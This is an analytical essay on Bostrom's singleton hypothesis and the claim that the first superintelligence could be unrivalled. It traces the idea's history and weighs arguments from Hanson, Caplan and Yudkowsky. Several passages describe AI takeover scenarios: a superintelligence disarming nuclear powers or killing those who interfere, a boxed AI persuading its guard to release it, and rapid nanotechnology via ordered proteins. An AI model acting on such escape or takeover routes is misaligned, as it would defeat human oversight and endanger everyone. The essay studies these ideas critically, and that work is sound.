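# The Singleton Hypothesis and the First Superintelligence as Arbiter of the Long-Run Future

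## What a singleton is and where the idea came from

In writing about the long-run future, a singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. The singleton hypothesis is his guess that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. In 2003 he also claimed that the first superintelligence, or whoever controls it, could be powerful enough to determine the future of civilization. Although a person can accept either claim and reject the other, together they explain why early writers on the dangers of AI thought that one project might determine the fate of everything humanity could ever reach.

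### Two powers

The standard text is *What is a Singleton?*, a seven-page note in which Bostrom (2006) names two powers that a singleton would have. A singleton could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it could effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

Any national government has a good deal of control over its domain. It collects taxes, and it can change its internal boundaries. In 2016 France cut the number of its regions in Europe from 22 to 13, and the regions that objected could not stop it. But the French government is not secure against every threat. Although it can put down a revolt, it cannot rule out defeat by a stronger state. The United Nations has neither that control nor that security. It depends on dues that its members sometimes fail to pay, and it could not survive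 if the strongest of them turned against it.

Tokugawa Japan is a closer case. For about two and a half centuries, the shoguns moved lords between domains and held their families hostage in Edo, and no rival inside the country could unseat them. But their supremacy depended on no stronger power reaching Japan, and the shogunate fell fifteen years after American warships arrived in 1853.

Bostrom's definition depends just as much on reach. He writes that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or alien civilizations within reach of Earth. A free colony on Mars could arm itself, outgrow the home planet, or take the asteroids first. The government on Earth could neither prevent the threat nor decide who gets the territory, so it would lack both powers the definition requires. On the other hand, many singletons could exist in one universe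 if they were too far apart ever to affect one another. The "world" in "world order" therefore covers everyone who can affect one another, whether or not they live on the same planet.

### What could count as one

Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A friendly superintelligent machine would also be one, provided that nothing else could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Another example is the "transcending upload", a human mind that is copied into a computer, enhanced until it is superintelligent, and then comes to dominate the world.

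Bostrom's remaining examples are stranger. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values. Bostrom counts those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in his broad sense. In the other, a moral code spreads under which followers give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people have adopted it and can monitor and enforce compliance well enough, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code may become universal. A merchants' guild whose members prefer to trade with one another attracts new members in the same way. Such a code has no central government, which is why Bostrom treats world government as only one of many types of singleton.

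A singleton need not be a single mind or a tyrant. It could contain a huge variety of agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what it does. It must have the two powers, but it may hardly ever use them. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as basic security, and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. Singletons could be good, bad or neutral, but all of them would be able to solve global coordination problems. In these situations, such as an arms race, everyone would gain if all held back, but each party gains by pressing on.

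The definition is so broad that somebody who learned the singleton hypothesis was true would still not know whether a democracy, a dictator or a machine would govern the world. Some of the cases it covers may not involve a single agency at all. Two passengers who both want the last seat in a lifeboat have the same goal in a sense, but they will fight over it. Bostrom counts a moral code as a singleton only if it is prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour across world society. He states no such condition for shared values, though they seem to need one.

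Later usage has mostly supplied it. In the entry that Pablo created for the Effective Altruism Forum, humanity forms a singleton when it behaves roughly like a coherent agent. *Singleton*, a similar entry on the forum LessWrong by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues, keeps Bostrom's two powers but adds that a singleton need not support a civilization and might destroy the existing one when it takes power.

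### From convergence to the singleton, 1997 to 2006

A precursor of the idea appeared in a discussion of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of aliens. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, an essay he revised until September 1998, Bostrom (1997) argued that a civilization able to build self-copying probes could start colonizing its galaxy by launching just one. If there were billions of advanced civilizations, it would be extraordinary for all of them to decline. Bostrom suggested that superhuman AI could lead them all to do so. If there is a sound reason against indiscriminate colonization, every such AI might find it. Each could then take power, or explain the reason so clearly that its government gave way. Bostrom's "strong convergence hypothesis" is that all sufficiently advanced cultures converge in this way, and he judged it "not as implausible as it first might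 seem".

Convergence in this sense means that many civilizations grow alike, whether or not any one of them has a single authority at the top. But the same essay contains a story, which Bostrom called somewhat ludicrous, that describes what is effectively a singleton, though not by that name. In every civilization like ours, one of two religions emerges and inspires such zeal that it takes over the surrounding culture. It uses drugs and implanted electrodes to hold its strongholds and win converts. This method works better as the religion grows stronger, until it dominates the Earth and starts turning the cosmos into whatever it values most.

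The term "singleton" was in use by 8 September 1998 on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical future technology. Members spent that fortnight discussing the singularity, the point at which minds smarter than human ones are supposed to make the future unpredictable. A surviving selection of fifteen posts from the discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) includes several by Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who had popularized the notion, and by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI. Yudkowsky had attributed to Bostrom the idea of a "noncompetitive ecology". Bostrom (1998), in *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, replied that this could mislead, since a singleton could choose to contain "a tooth-and-claw ecology if it wanted to". He then quoted his own definition of a singleton as a power that faces no external competition and whose behaviour is constrained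 only by physical nature and its own standards. His "singleton thesis" was that a permanent singleton would form in the non-distant future.

By November, Bostrom was still looking for a really good definition, but he described the concept in a message to the same list, *Re: SI: Singleton and programming* (Bostrom, 1998). A singleton could have one mind or contain many independent ones, and the concept had "more to do with global efficiency" than with unity of mind. To illustrate this, he used a paper by the economist Robin Hanson about a Darwinian race to colonize space, in which the racers burn up the resources they are racing for. Bostrom thought that scenario was incompatible with the singleton hypothesis because it would be wasteful for the whole. He left open what purpose the efficiency would serve. A singleton could adopt any of many global goals, including letting humans and their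 successors live as they please without coercion.

In the same message, Bostrom described Yudkowsky as thinking that whatever came after the singularity could take care of itself. Bostrom replied that several paths might be possible and that human choices made beforehand might decide between them, which is why the subject mattered to him.

Over the next few years, Bostrom used the concept in his papers. In May 2001 he circulated a draft of what became Bostrom (2004), *The Future of Human Evolution*, in which he argues that steering evolution would require a singleton and lists "a stable alliance of leading powers" among the forms one could take. An appendix to Bostrom (2002), *Existential Risks*, defines a singleton in passing as an organization with only one independent agent at the highest level. In a footnote to the 2006 note, he describes it as a write-up of informal remarks he published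 in 2002, but he doesn't say where. The remarks could be either that appendix or a working paper with the same title as the note, which *Nick Bostrom's home page* listed in early 2003 under the heading "half-baked". He finished the note in 2005, and the journal *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* published it the following year.

Both the definition and the thesis changed between the email and the note. The 1998 definition mentioned only external competition, and the later one adds internal threats. The thesis lost its near date and the word "permanent". In the note, the thesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will "eventually" form a singleton. Bostrom thinks this is more likely true than not, and adds that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable". The weaker version is easier to defend, and it is also very hard to refute because "eventually" sets no deadline.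 Only extinction, or independent colonies scattering beyond each other's reach, would count decisively against it.

### Four claims that travel together

Some popular summaries have since written permanence back into the definition of a singleton, and a good deal of argument about AI slides from one proposition to another in much the same way. It helps to separate four of them:

1. A singleton will eventually form. This is the singleton hypothesis.
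2. The first superintelligence would be unrivalled, and so it, or whoever controls it, could determine the future of civilization. This is the first-superintelligence claim.
3. The resulting order would be permanent.
4. The stakes are astronomical.

People conflate these claims because a single scenario can make all of them true. *Existential Risks* briefly describes one in which a small group controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. The machine arises suddenly and takes over the world, and the stable regime that follows realizes only a small part of the good that was possible.

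Yet each claim needs its own kind of support. Political history is evidence about whether the world will unite, but it is almost no evidence about whether one AI project could outrun the others. Whether a singleton would be permanent depends on techniques of control and on the physics of governing at a distance. A permanent singleton would produce lock-in, a state in which some feature of civilization, such as its ruling values, can no longer change for an extremely long time. The size of the stakes is a question for cosmology and ethics, and it depends on the cosmic endowment, meaning all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Bostrom advertised a 2003 paper on the subject with the line "Suns are illuminating and heating empty rooms." If the endowment is as large as he believes, the stakes are astronomical whether or not a singleton ever forms.

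The term "existential risk" covers stakes of this kind. Bostrom defined it in 2002 as a risk that, if realized, would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or severely and permanently reduce its potential. *Existential Risk*, a later paper, describes this as the potential for "desirable future development". Under either definition, a world in which everybody survives can still be an existential catastrophe if most of that potential is lost, as it could be under a bad singleton.

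The singleton hypothesis and the first-superintelligence claim are the two claims that people most often treat as one. Two hypothetical cases will illustrate the difference.

Suppose that several countries build superintelligent machines within a few months of one another, and none can overrule the rest. The outcome is multipolar, meaning that several independent powers, human or artificial, exist side by side. After three hundred years, a near-war over the outer planets frightens them all into a treaty. Their machines can inspect one another's motives, so each power can bind itself permanently and prove that it has done so. *The Future of Human Evolution* discusses permanent commitments of this sort, perhaps made through mind-scanning, and counts the resulting alliance as a kind of singleton. In this scenario the singleton hypothesis comes true, but only centuries after the first superintelligence,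 which was one power among several.

Now suppose instead that the first superintelligence has no rival anywhere. It takes control of the Earth, reorganizes everything, and sends ships to settle other stars. Messages to those settlements take decades to arrive, and later millennia. Although the superintelligence started without a rival, its control doesn't last, because its distant branches rebuild themselves to suit local conditions, stop obeying, and become independent powers that never reunite.

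Whether there was ever a singleton depends on which definition one uses. By that of 1998 there was, because for a long time the machine faced no external competition, though the thesis of that year fails because the singleton did not last. By the later definition there probably never was one. An agency that could not keep its own branches in line did not have the ability to prevent internal threats. (Had it possessed that ability and chosen to dissolve itself, the answer would be different, and the singleton hypothesis would be true of a singleton that came and went.)

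A footnote in Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* treats the break-up of a space-colonizing singleton as "at root a technical problem". He would give every colonizer a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, require that its offspring share the desire, and tighten the checks as technology improves, so that the probability of defection approaches zero. A singleton could also delay wide-ranging colonization until it had the means to do this. This might work, but the singleton would then depend on control technology to stay together, and the machine's early superiority does not by itself provide that technology.

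The two claims are still related. An unrivalled first superintelligence would be about the most direct route to a singleton that anyone has described, so evidence for one claim raises the odds of the other. The treaty shows only that there are other routes, and the break-up shows only that this route can fail.

### The dispute about AI, and who is in it

Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the ablest humans at nearly everything, explicitly including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. The definition leaves open what a superintelligence runs on and whether it is conscious. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and it is called fast or slow depending on how long it takes. The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves AI and the improved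 AI makes the next improvements. The lead is the amount of time by which the foremost developer is ahead of the next. A decisive strategic advantage is enough superiority in power to dominate the world against all opposition. Even a long lead might not produce one if superintelligence turned out to be hard to use against people who were ready for it.

Bostrom, who was at the London School of Economics when he wrote those emails and later worked at Oxford, is the main source for both the singleton hypothesis and the first-superintelligence claim. Yudkowsky became the best-known advocate of the view that one AI could very quickly surpass everything else. Hanson has been the most persistent critic of that view and has contributed more than anyone else to the economic case for a world of many competing powers. A later, looser group, many of them AI safety researchers, share much of Yudkowsky's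 fear of AI but expect a slower takeoff, with power distributed among many systems and their owners.

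## The case that civilization will come under a single authority

In his 2006 note, Bostrom gave four reasons to think the singleton hypothesis "more likely true than not". Societies have merged into ever larger units over history, and new technology could make a world authority easier to run. A breakthrough in AI, or in machines that build things atom by atom, might also put one group so far ahead that it could stop everyone else from catching up. Finally, people might come to want a singleton to solve problems that nothing else can. He gave each reason only a paragraph or so. The last is the best supported, because it draws on two longer works about the far future, Robin Hanson's model of space colonization and Bostrom's own paper on evolution.

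### The trend towards larger societies

For most of their history, humans lived in small bands. Chiefdoms followed, then city-states and nation states, and more recently regional alliances and international bodies. Bostrom cites *Nonzero*, a book by the journalist Robert Wright, for this pattern, and he thinks extrapolating it leads to a singleton.

Some political scientists expect the same thing. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, describes renewed interest in the subject among international relations scholars. Alexander Wendt, one of the best-known theorists in the field, had called a world government "inevitable", though others argued for a much looser system.

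The record since 1945 fits the trend badly. The United Nations began that year with 51 members and now has 193. Some of the new members, such as Switzerland, were already countries in 1945, but most of the increase came from the break-up of empires. Dozens of countries emerged from the British and French empires, and fifteen from the Soviet Union.

A defender of the trend could reply that the number of sovereign states is the wrong measure. The new countries trade, sign treaties and sit on international committees, so the world may have become more integrated even as their number rose. That is fair, but it replaces a trend towards bigger political units with one towards more cooperation between them. Nation states were bigger than city-states and could still tax people and send in soldiers, whereas the United Nations is a forum for governments that keep their own taxes and soldiers. The trend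 towards bigger units with armies has reversed since 1945, and cooperation between such units could continue to grow for ever without producing a highest authority.

The final merger would also differ from many earlier ones because, barring contact with aliens, there would be no outside enemy to unite against. The American colonies joined together against Britain, and the German states united in 1871 during a war with France.

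### Lie detectors and secret codes

Bostrom thinks several technologies could help a singleton form, including better communications, AI, mind control and surveillance, especially reliable lie detection. Lie detection would matter because countries hesitate to disarm when they suspect one another of cheating. If inspectors could ask a general whether his government had hidden any missiles, and know whether his answer was true, much of that suspicion would go away. But a dictator could use the same technology on his own officers. It makes both a peaceful federation and a world tyranny easier to build, and gives little indication of which to expect.

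Bostrom also admits that some technology works against central control. As more of life and business moves online, cryptography may let people hide their messages and money from any central power. He thinks this would hinder only singletons that depend on strong centralized control. It might not affect a universal moral code, which he also counts as a possible singleton.

He gives no weights to the considerations on either side, so the argument from technology adds little on its own. A decisive lead is a stronger reason to expect a single authority if one group gets such a lead, because that group could establish one without a historical trend or anyone's consent.

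### Demand for coordination

Bostrom's last argument is that support for a singleton could grow gradually if the world has problems that only a singleton can solve and those problems become more obvious. A catastrophe could speed this up. The League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and he suggests that a war fought with weapons of mass destruction might have a similar effect.

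This argument doesn't require AI, so someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can still accept the singleton hypothesis. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union rejected it. Suppose that a nuclear war in the 1950s had destroyed twenty cities, and that the frightened survivors had then given a world government all the remaining bombs and the power to tax and settle borders. With human inspectors and paper records, that government might have become strong enough to put down any revolt, which would have made it a singleton.

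Bostrom lists four problems that a singleton could solve, beginning with arms races. Another is extreme inequality, in which one state or small group gains a decisive technological advantage and takes enormous resources for itself. Such a group might well form a singleton of its own, but Bostrom argues that one created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. The other two problems are a race to colonize space and a form of evolution that destroys what people value. Both lie far in the future, and the argument that only a singleton could solve these problems rests mostly on them.

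### Burning the cosmic commons

The model of the space race comes from *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998). In the model, space is almost empty except for scattered "oases", such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis and founds a colony, which grows on the local resources and then launches its own seeds. Nobody enforces property rights over an unoccupied oasis, so whoever arrives first keeps it. Hanson thinks such rights would be especially hard to enforce against ships travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

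He also assumes that colonists have varied values, or at least values that can mutate, and that each colony can act on its own. Some colonists will want to settle down and enjoy their new star. They may have happy lives, but the frontier will move on without them, and the colonists who reach the next empty oases will be the descendants of those who hurried. If this goes on long enough, the frontier will contain only colonists who do whatever it takes to stay there, even if nobody planned or wanted that at the start.

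The central equation, slightly simplified, is

G = R / (C × A)

Here G is the number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver to the next region of space. R is the amount of resources it has gathered by launch, minus those used for the launcher, and C is the amount each seed requires. A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. Waiting longer raises R, and flying farther raises A.

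If one seed in a hundred survives, a colony that waits until it can build 1,000 seeds founds ten new colonies. A hastier neighbour that launches when it can build only 200 founds two. That is still more than enough to replace itself, and its new colonies reach the next oases first. Then an even hastier line overtakes them, perhaps by flying farther and accepting heavier losses.

The process stops when G has fallen to 1. In Hanson's model, frontier colonists choose the combination of waiting time, distance, speed and seed design that gives the fastest average advance, provided that each colony still just replaces itself. On average, only one of the seeds launched from a frontier oasis survives to found another colony. The colony may grow enormously, but it uses that growth to build seeds that are lost on the way.

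If the danger is the same on every stretch of the flight, even hurried frontier colonists will wait to launch until their growth at home has begun to slow. They will also put a lot of resources into making their seeds sturdy. Where only one seed in a trillion would survive, a seed that is twice as hard to destroy has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, so it is worth up to a million times the resources.

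Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly unburned. The racers use up whatever supports rapid growth and ignore resources that take too long to become useful, which may include most of a star's light. Hanson thought this could explain why humans see so much apparently unused matter and energy in the sky even if a wave of colonists has already passed. Those who fall behind the frontier keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry after it "rather than staying behind to build stable long-lasting civilizations".

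A single owner of all the oases would have no reason to behave like this, since it would have no rivals to race to each star. It could send fewer ships and let the colonies keep most of what they grow.

But a single authority would have to act early. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) discussed enforcement with Wei Dai, a computer engineer in the same circle of futurists. Any property rights that had an effect would slow colonization, so a colonist who ignored them could get ahead. The resources needed to catch that colonist rise roughly exponentially with the size of the head start. Dai answered that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area. If so, the first ships would have to carry enforcers, because a police force that set out later would probably never arrive. Hanson (2008) later wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends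 on how strongly our descendants coordinate "during a crucial era".

Bostrom cites Hanson's model as a prediction of what would happen without a singleton, which goes further than Hanson's 1998 paper does. Hanson predicts a race only if colonists are diverse, independent and unable to enforce property rights, and if selection has had time to take effect. He leaves other forms of coordination among colonies for later research.

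A weakness of Hanson's model is that it needs time. Settlers cross space in many hops, and selection can favour the hasty at each one. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that colonization over very long ranges would involve few generations and limited resources. If most ships fly directly from home to distant galaxies, selection has hardly any generations in which to change their designers' values, so those values may survive the trip.

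Hanson himself thought the most serious omission was slower waves of colonists with different preferences, who might live on what the first wave left behind. But a second wave traveling from the same origin at 79 percent of the first wave's speed would reach only about half the volume, because volume grows with the cube of distance.

### Evolution with nobody in charge

Bostrom's 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution* applies similar reasoning to minds. He gives two reasons to doubt that evolution, having led from bacteria to Mozart, will go on producing better things. The past progress may have been luck, and only the planets where the luck held would have anyone on them to observe it. Even if the progress was more than luck, it could still stop.

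Selection already acts on people, though slowly. Bostrom (2009) mentions the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control. According to a 1985 study, the average Hutterite woman had nine children, so the sect grew even though many members left. Selection could act much faster on uploaded human minds, because an upload could reproduce as quickly as it could buy hardware. A successful design could soon fill an economy.

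In the first of Bostrom's two scenarios, the mindless outsourcers, uploads begin to hire specialized software for tasks they used to do themselves. An upload that needs arithmetic only at tax time can rent a module for it, then another to put its thoughts into words, and eventually one to make its decisions. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves lose business to more efficient competitors. Eventually there may be no complete minds left, only modules that trade with one another. If consciousness requires a unified mind, the result is a rich and technologically advanced society in which no one is conscious.

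In Bostrom's second scenario, which he calls "all work and no fun", consciousness survives but the things that make it worth having disappear. People like jokes, music, games and friendship because these tastes helped their ancestors to survive or attract mates. Some of these activities may have worked as displays of fitness, since a dull or sickly person finds it hard to be funny or dance well. If future employers and partners can inspect a mind directly, such displays would be a waste of time. Endless, repetitive labour might then be the most successful way to live, and minds that never want a day off would multiply and displace those that do.

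Bostrom calls agents who spend part of their resources on such worthwhile things "eudaemonic". They could be outcompeted in two senses. In the milder sense, their wealth grows, but more slowly than everyone else's, so their share of the total shrinks towards zero. In the harsher sense, their wealth itself shrinks until nothing is left.

Losers in the harsher sense would cease to exist, while losers in the milder sense might live on with what they already own as their neighbours grew and took most of the universe. That would be an enormous loss if one cares about how the cosmic endowment is used, but the surviving losers would be fine as long as their neighbours respected their property.

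Bostrom's remedy is to change which kinds of mind selection favors. An authority could tax joyless workers and subsidize eudaemonic ones, or restrict how fast certain kinds of mind may copy themselves. A single country that tried this would make itself poorer, and countries that didn't would outgrow it. Private generosity has the same problem, because those who give away resources have less to grow with. Only an authority over all the competitors could change the rules without being outcompeted, which is why Bostrom thinks this requires a singleton.

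The argument is conditional, because Bostrom claims only that there is no firm reason to suppose evolution will always push in desirable directions, not that it will go badly. Eudaemonic agents also may not have to lose, since they could live austerely while the competition lasts and start enjoying themselves once there are no unclaimed resources left. But they would have to keep their values through a very long period of self-denial, which is likely to last longer the less agents coordinate.

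### Does a need for a singleton make one likely?

Even if Hanson and Bostrom are right about both problems, showing that a singleton would be useful doesn't show that one will form. Founding a world authority is itself a global coordination problem, and each country would rather the others gave up their weapons first. Governments too suspicious to stop an arms race are probably too suspicious to create a body that would stop it for them, which is roughly why the Baruch Plan failed. People today also won't vote for a world government to prevent distant stars from being used inefficiently.

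Treaties may also be enough for some problems. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that the world's problems do not require a world government. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is about the best example of a treaty that has been enough. Every country in the United Nations has ratified it, and the world has stopped making nearly all of the chemicals it covers. The treaty restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave them a good reason to join.

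Protecting the ozone layer was fairly easy, though, because substitutes existed and a little cheating did only a little damage. Nuclear weapons have been harder to control. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea withdrew from it and built a bomb. In Hanson's race, a single undetected cheat could get beyond the reach of any enforcer. The case for a singleton is strongest where one defector can ruin things for everyone, and much weaker elsewhere.

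Bostrom defines a singleton so broadly that it is hard to say whether treaties support his hypothesis. If countries kept signing them until they had a reliable system of inspection and punishment covering every important subject, he could call that system a singleton. A sceptic looking at the same system would say the treaties had made a singleton unnecessary.

Bostrom also counts convergent values as a possible singleton, which causes a worse problem. Selection has given Hanson's frontier colonists the same goal, in that each wants to reach the next oasis before the others. If that kind of agreement were enough, the colonists would count as a singleton even while running the race that a singleton is supposed to prevent. Requiring everyone to want the same outcome for the world would give the hypothesis some content again, but would also make it less probable, because values would have to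 converge much more deeply.

In 2019 Bostrom published a later version of the coordination argument, the vulnerable world hypothesis, which makes no prediction about a singleton. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. According to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, he defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. If a nuclear bomb had needed only some glass, metal and a battery, one murderous person in a million would have been enough to cause such devastation.

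Bostrom concludes that general protection would require extremely effective, surveillance-based policing within states and global governance strong enough to restrain the states themselves. A world with both would be close to a singleton. He presents the need for protection as one reason to move toward such a world, but declines to judge whether it outweighs the reasons against. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way and points to the downsides of relying too much on governance.

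### All the eggs in one basket

Among the dangers Bostrom's 2006 note lists is that if a singleton turns bad, the whole civilization does. A state can turn bad too, but it has neighbors. If its economic system is ruinous, it may fall behind its rivals, and they may invade it. Its people can leave, inventions from abroad eventually reach it, and the sight of happier countries encourages reformers. None of this would happen under a bad singleton, because there would be no other countries.

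A singleton could also have drawbacks such as extra layers of bureaucracy, though Bostrom thinks these would vary a great deal with the kind of singleton. Trying to create one by force could itself be disastrous if other powers were strong enough to fight back. He adds that trying to prevent one could sometimes be just as risky. The main objection in the Cato Institute essay is that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". Another is that voters would know even less about a world government than they do about a national one.

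The economist Bryan Caplan examined the worst case, totalitarian government, in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). He uses the term for regimes like those of Stalin, Hitler and Mao, which tried to remake human nature by terror. The main ones did not last long, and Caplan thinks this was mostly luck. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and fell only because he lost a war that he could have avoided. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Their systems were most secure when they performed worst, with millions starving, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good.

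Caplan thinks succession ended totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers return to something like private agriculture. Much later, the Soviet leadership chose Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms grew beyond his control. New leaders were repeatedly less committed to the system than the old ones. Caplan thinks the main reason was that senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system.

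A regime can shut out the outside world, as Albania did under communism, but then it stops learning and falls behind countries that could eventually overthrow it. A totalitarian state that covered the whole world would not face this dilemma. Its officials would have no better society to look at, and it could stagnate indefinitely without falling behind anyone. Wright thought that a world with international inspectors would give up very little freedom in exchange for protection from biological weapons. Caplan therefore objects that this is best-case thinking.

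His evidence is thin, as he partly admits. He counts the collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one data point because the events were so interconnected. North Korea, which he mentions as a hermit kingdom, suggests that a ruling family can handle succession fairly well even with a free and much richer country next door. This supports his claim that totalitarian regimes can last, but it also suggests that comparison with the outside world may matter less than he thinks.

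Caplan also differs from Bostrom about which technologies to fear. He argues that better surveillance would make it easier to root out dissidents, but that Stalin rooted them out without it, and that it would do little to expose a secret sceptic at the top of the party. In his summary of the chapter at Econlib (2005), he wrote that the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession, and the great political danger is movement towards world government. In a later Econlib post (2008), he repeated his estimate, which he calls a guess, of a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more.

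Bostrom replies to such worries that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies inside it. One region could try a new economic system while its neighbours watched, and people could move if they disliked the results. This would restore much of what competition between countries now provides, including the comparison that undid the Soviet elite. But it would work only while the singleton stayed good. By Caplan's reasoning, a prosperous, free province would be a threat to a bad ruler, who would have the power to close it down.

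## The case that the first superintelligence would be unrivalled

The first-superintelligence claim describes one AI getting so far ahead of everything else that nobody can overrule it. This would be a much quicker route to a united world than treaties and shared moral codes, which might take centuries. The claim grew out of an older idea about machines that improve themselves. As Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that machines smart enough to make themselves smarter would quickly leave human intelligence far behind, which he called an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 Vernor Vinge added that strongly superhuman minds would be more than fast human ones, since even a greatly sped-up dog's mind would probably never reach a human insight.

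### Bostrom's argument of 2003

The claim itself comes from a short paper on machine ethics. Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, offered only "a cartoonish sketch" of his ideas, and he scattered the reasons for this one over several pages. Put together, they make roughly this argument:

1. A superintelligence would be much better at research and technological development than any human, and "possibly" better than all humans taken together.
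2. The first superintelligence would therefore quickly develop any technology that people can now foresee. Bostrom calls this "likely", and his examples include weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power".
3. A superintelligence would lead to more advanced ones, because it could create better hardware and improve its own source code.
4. Once the hardware exists, copying an artificial mind costs almost nothing, so such minds could quickly become very numerous.
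5. The final stage, from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, "may" be very rapid, "perhaps a matter of days rather than years".
6. It is therefore "plausible" that the first superintelligence would be very powerful, and "quite possibly, it would be unrivalled".

Bostrom uses "unrivalled" to mean that the first superintelligence could bring about almost any outcome and defeat any attempt to keep it from its main goal. It might kill everyone who could interfere, persuade them not to, or block their attempts.

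The hedges matter because they compound. Someone might give a 70 percent chance to superhuman research, a 70 percent chance to rapid invention given such research, and a 50 percent chance to a sudden final stage given both. The chance of all three would then be about 25 percent. That is still high enough to worry about, and "quite possibly" doesn't commit Bostrom to a higher figure.

Most of the premises would also apply to a later superintelligence, which would be just as brilliant at research and as easy to copy, so the first one's advantage has to come from timing. Suppose one laboratory builds a human-level AI in March and another does so in May. If the March AI needs three weeks to become superintelligent and invent a way to disarm everyone, it can shut the other laboratory down before May. If it needs five years, the May AI will be two months behind for nearly all of that time, and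 neither may ever be able to overrule the other.

The argument therefore depends mainly on the final stage being sudden, or on a lead long enough to make up for a slower one. Bostrom expects it to be sudden because getting from present technology to human-level AI looks much harder than getting from there to superintelligence. Even if he is right, the easier step could still take longer than a few days.

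Critics question the other premises too. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* divides the dispute into how much more capable than humans an AI could become and how much time and how many resources that would take. The physicist David Deutsch doubts that AI is special at all. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an online list of objections and replies, quotes his remark that "we already have billions of humans". The list's reply is that digital minds would have the advantages of speed, easy copying and shared goals.

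Deutsch is right that large numbers of intelligent beings do not automatically take over the world. Eight billion humans want different things and spend much of their effort competing with one another. A billion copies of one AI might instead work as a team, which would make them far more formidable. But copying a mind does not guarantee teamwork, because if the original wants to be in charge, each copy will want to be in charge itself.

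Bostrom also considered whether the makers could keep the machine on an isolated computer and communicate with it only by text. He thought it might persuade them to release it, and cited "some preliminary experimental evidence" from a game in which Yudkowsky played the AI over text chat and a volunteer played the guard. Twice in 2002 the volunteer agreed to let him out. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, and the guards had nothing real at stake, so the results show only that a determined person can sometimes persuade a volunteer to give in during a game.

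### Why self-improvement would favour the first mover

Yudkowsky (2001) had already gone further than Bostrom in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. His default scenario was a single "seed" AI, designed to improve itself, that goes through an extremely rapid takeoff. The AI would then develop nanotechnology, the machinery for building things atom by atom, as quickly as the physical work allowed, and would have, "at least in potential, nearly absolute physical power over our world".

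Yudkowsky assumed a fast takeoff partly out of caution. He pointed out that, to be conservative, a planner estimating a toll bridge's revenue should assume half the expected traffic, while the bridge's engineer should assume ten times the expected traffic, mostly fifteen-ton trucks. He thought that people designing a safe AI should reason like the engineer and prepare for a takeoff of weeks or hours. However, he also believed that an extremely rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome. Engineers can design for ten times the expected traffic without predicting it, so the bridge example doesn't support that belief.

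He based his case for such rapid invention partly on a specific technical route. In 2001 he wrote that an AI that could solve the protein folding problem could get nanotechnology about as fast as commercial laboratories could turn its designs into DNA and then into proteins. In a later version, the AI orders its proteins by courier and has the first simple machinery within about a week. That week would feel like more than 19,000 years to a mind running a million times faster than a human mind.

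In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold achieved the step that Yudkowsky had singled out, predicting the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods. Six years later, nobody has built the nanotechnology he had in mind. This suggests that he underestimated how much work remained after that step. It does not refute him, because AlphaFold is not a superintelligence and designing a working machine out of proteins is much harder than predicting their shapes.

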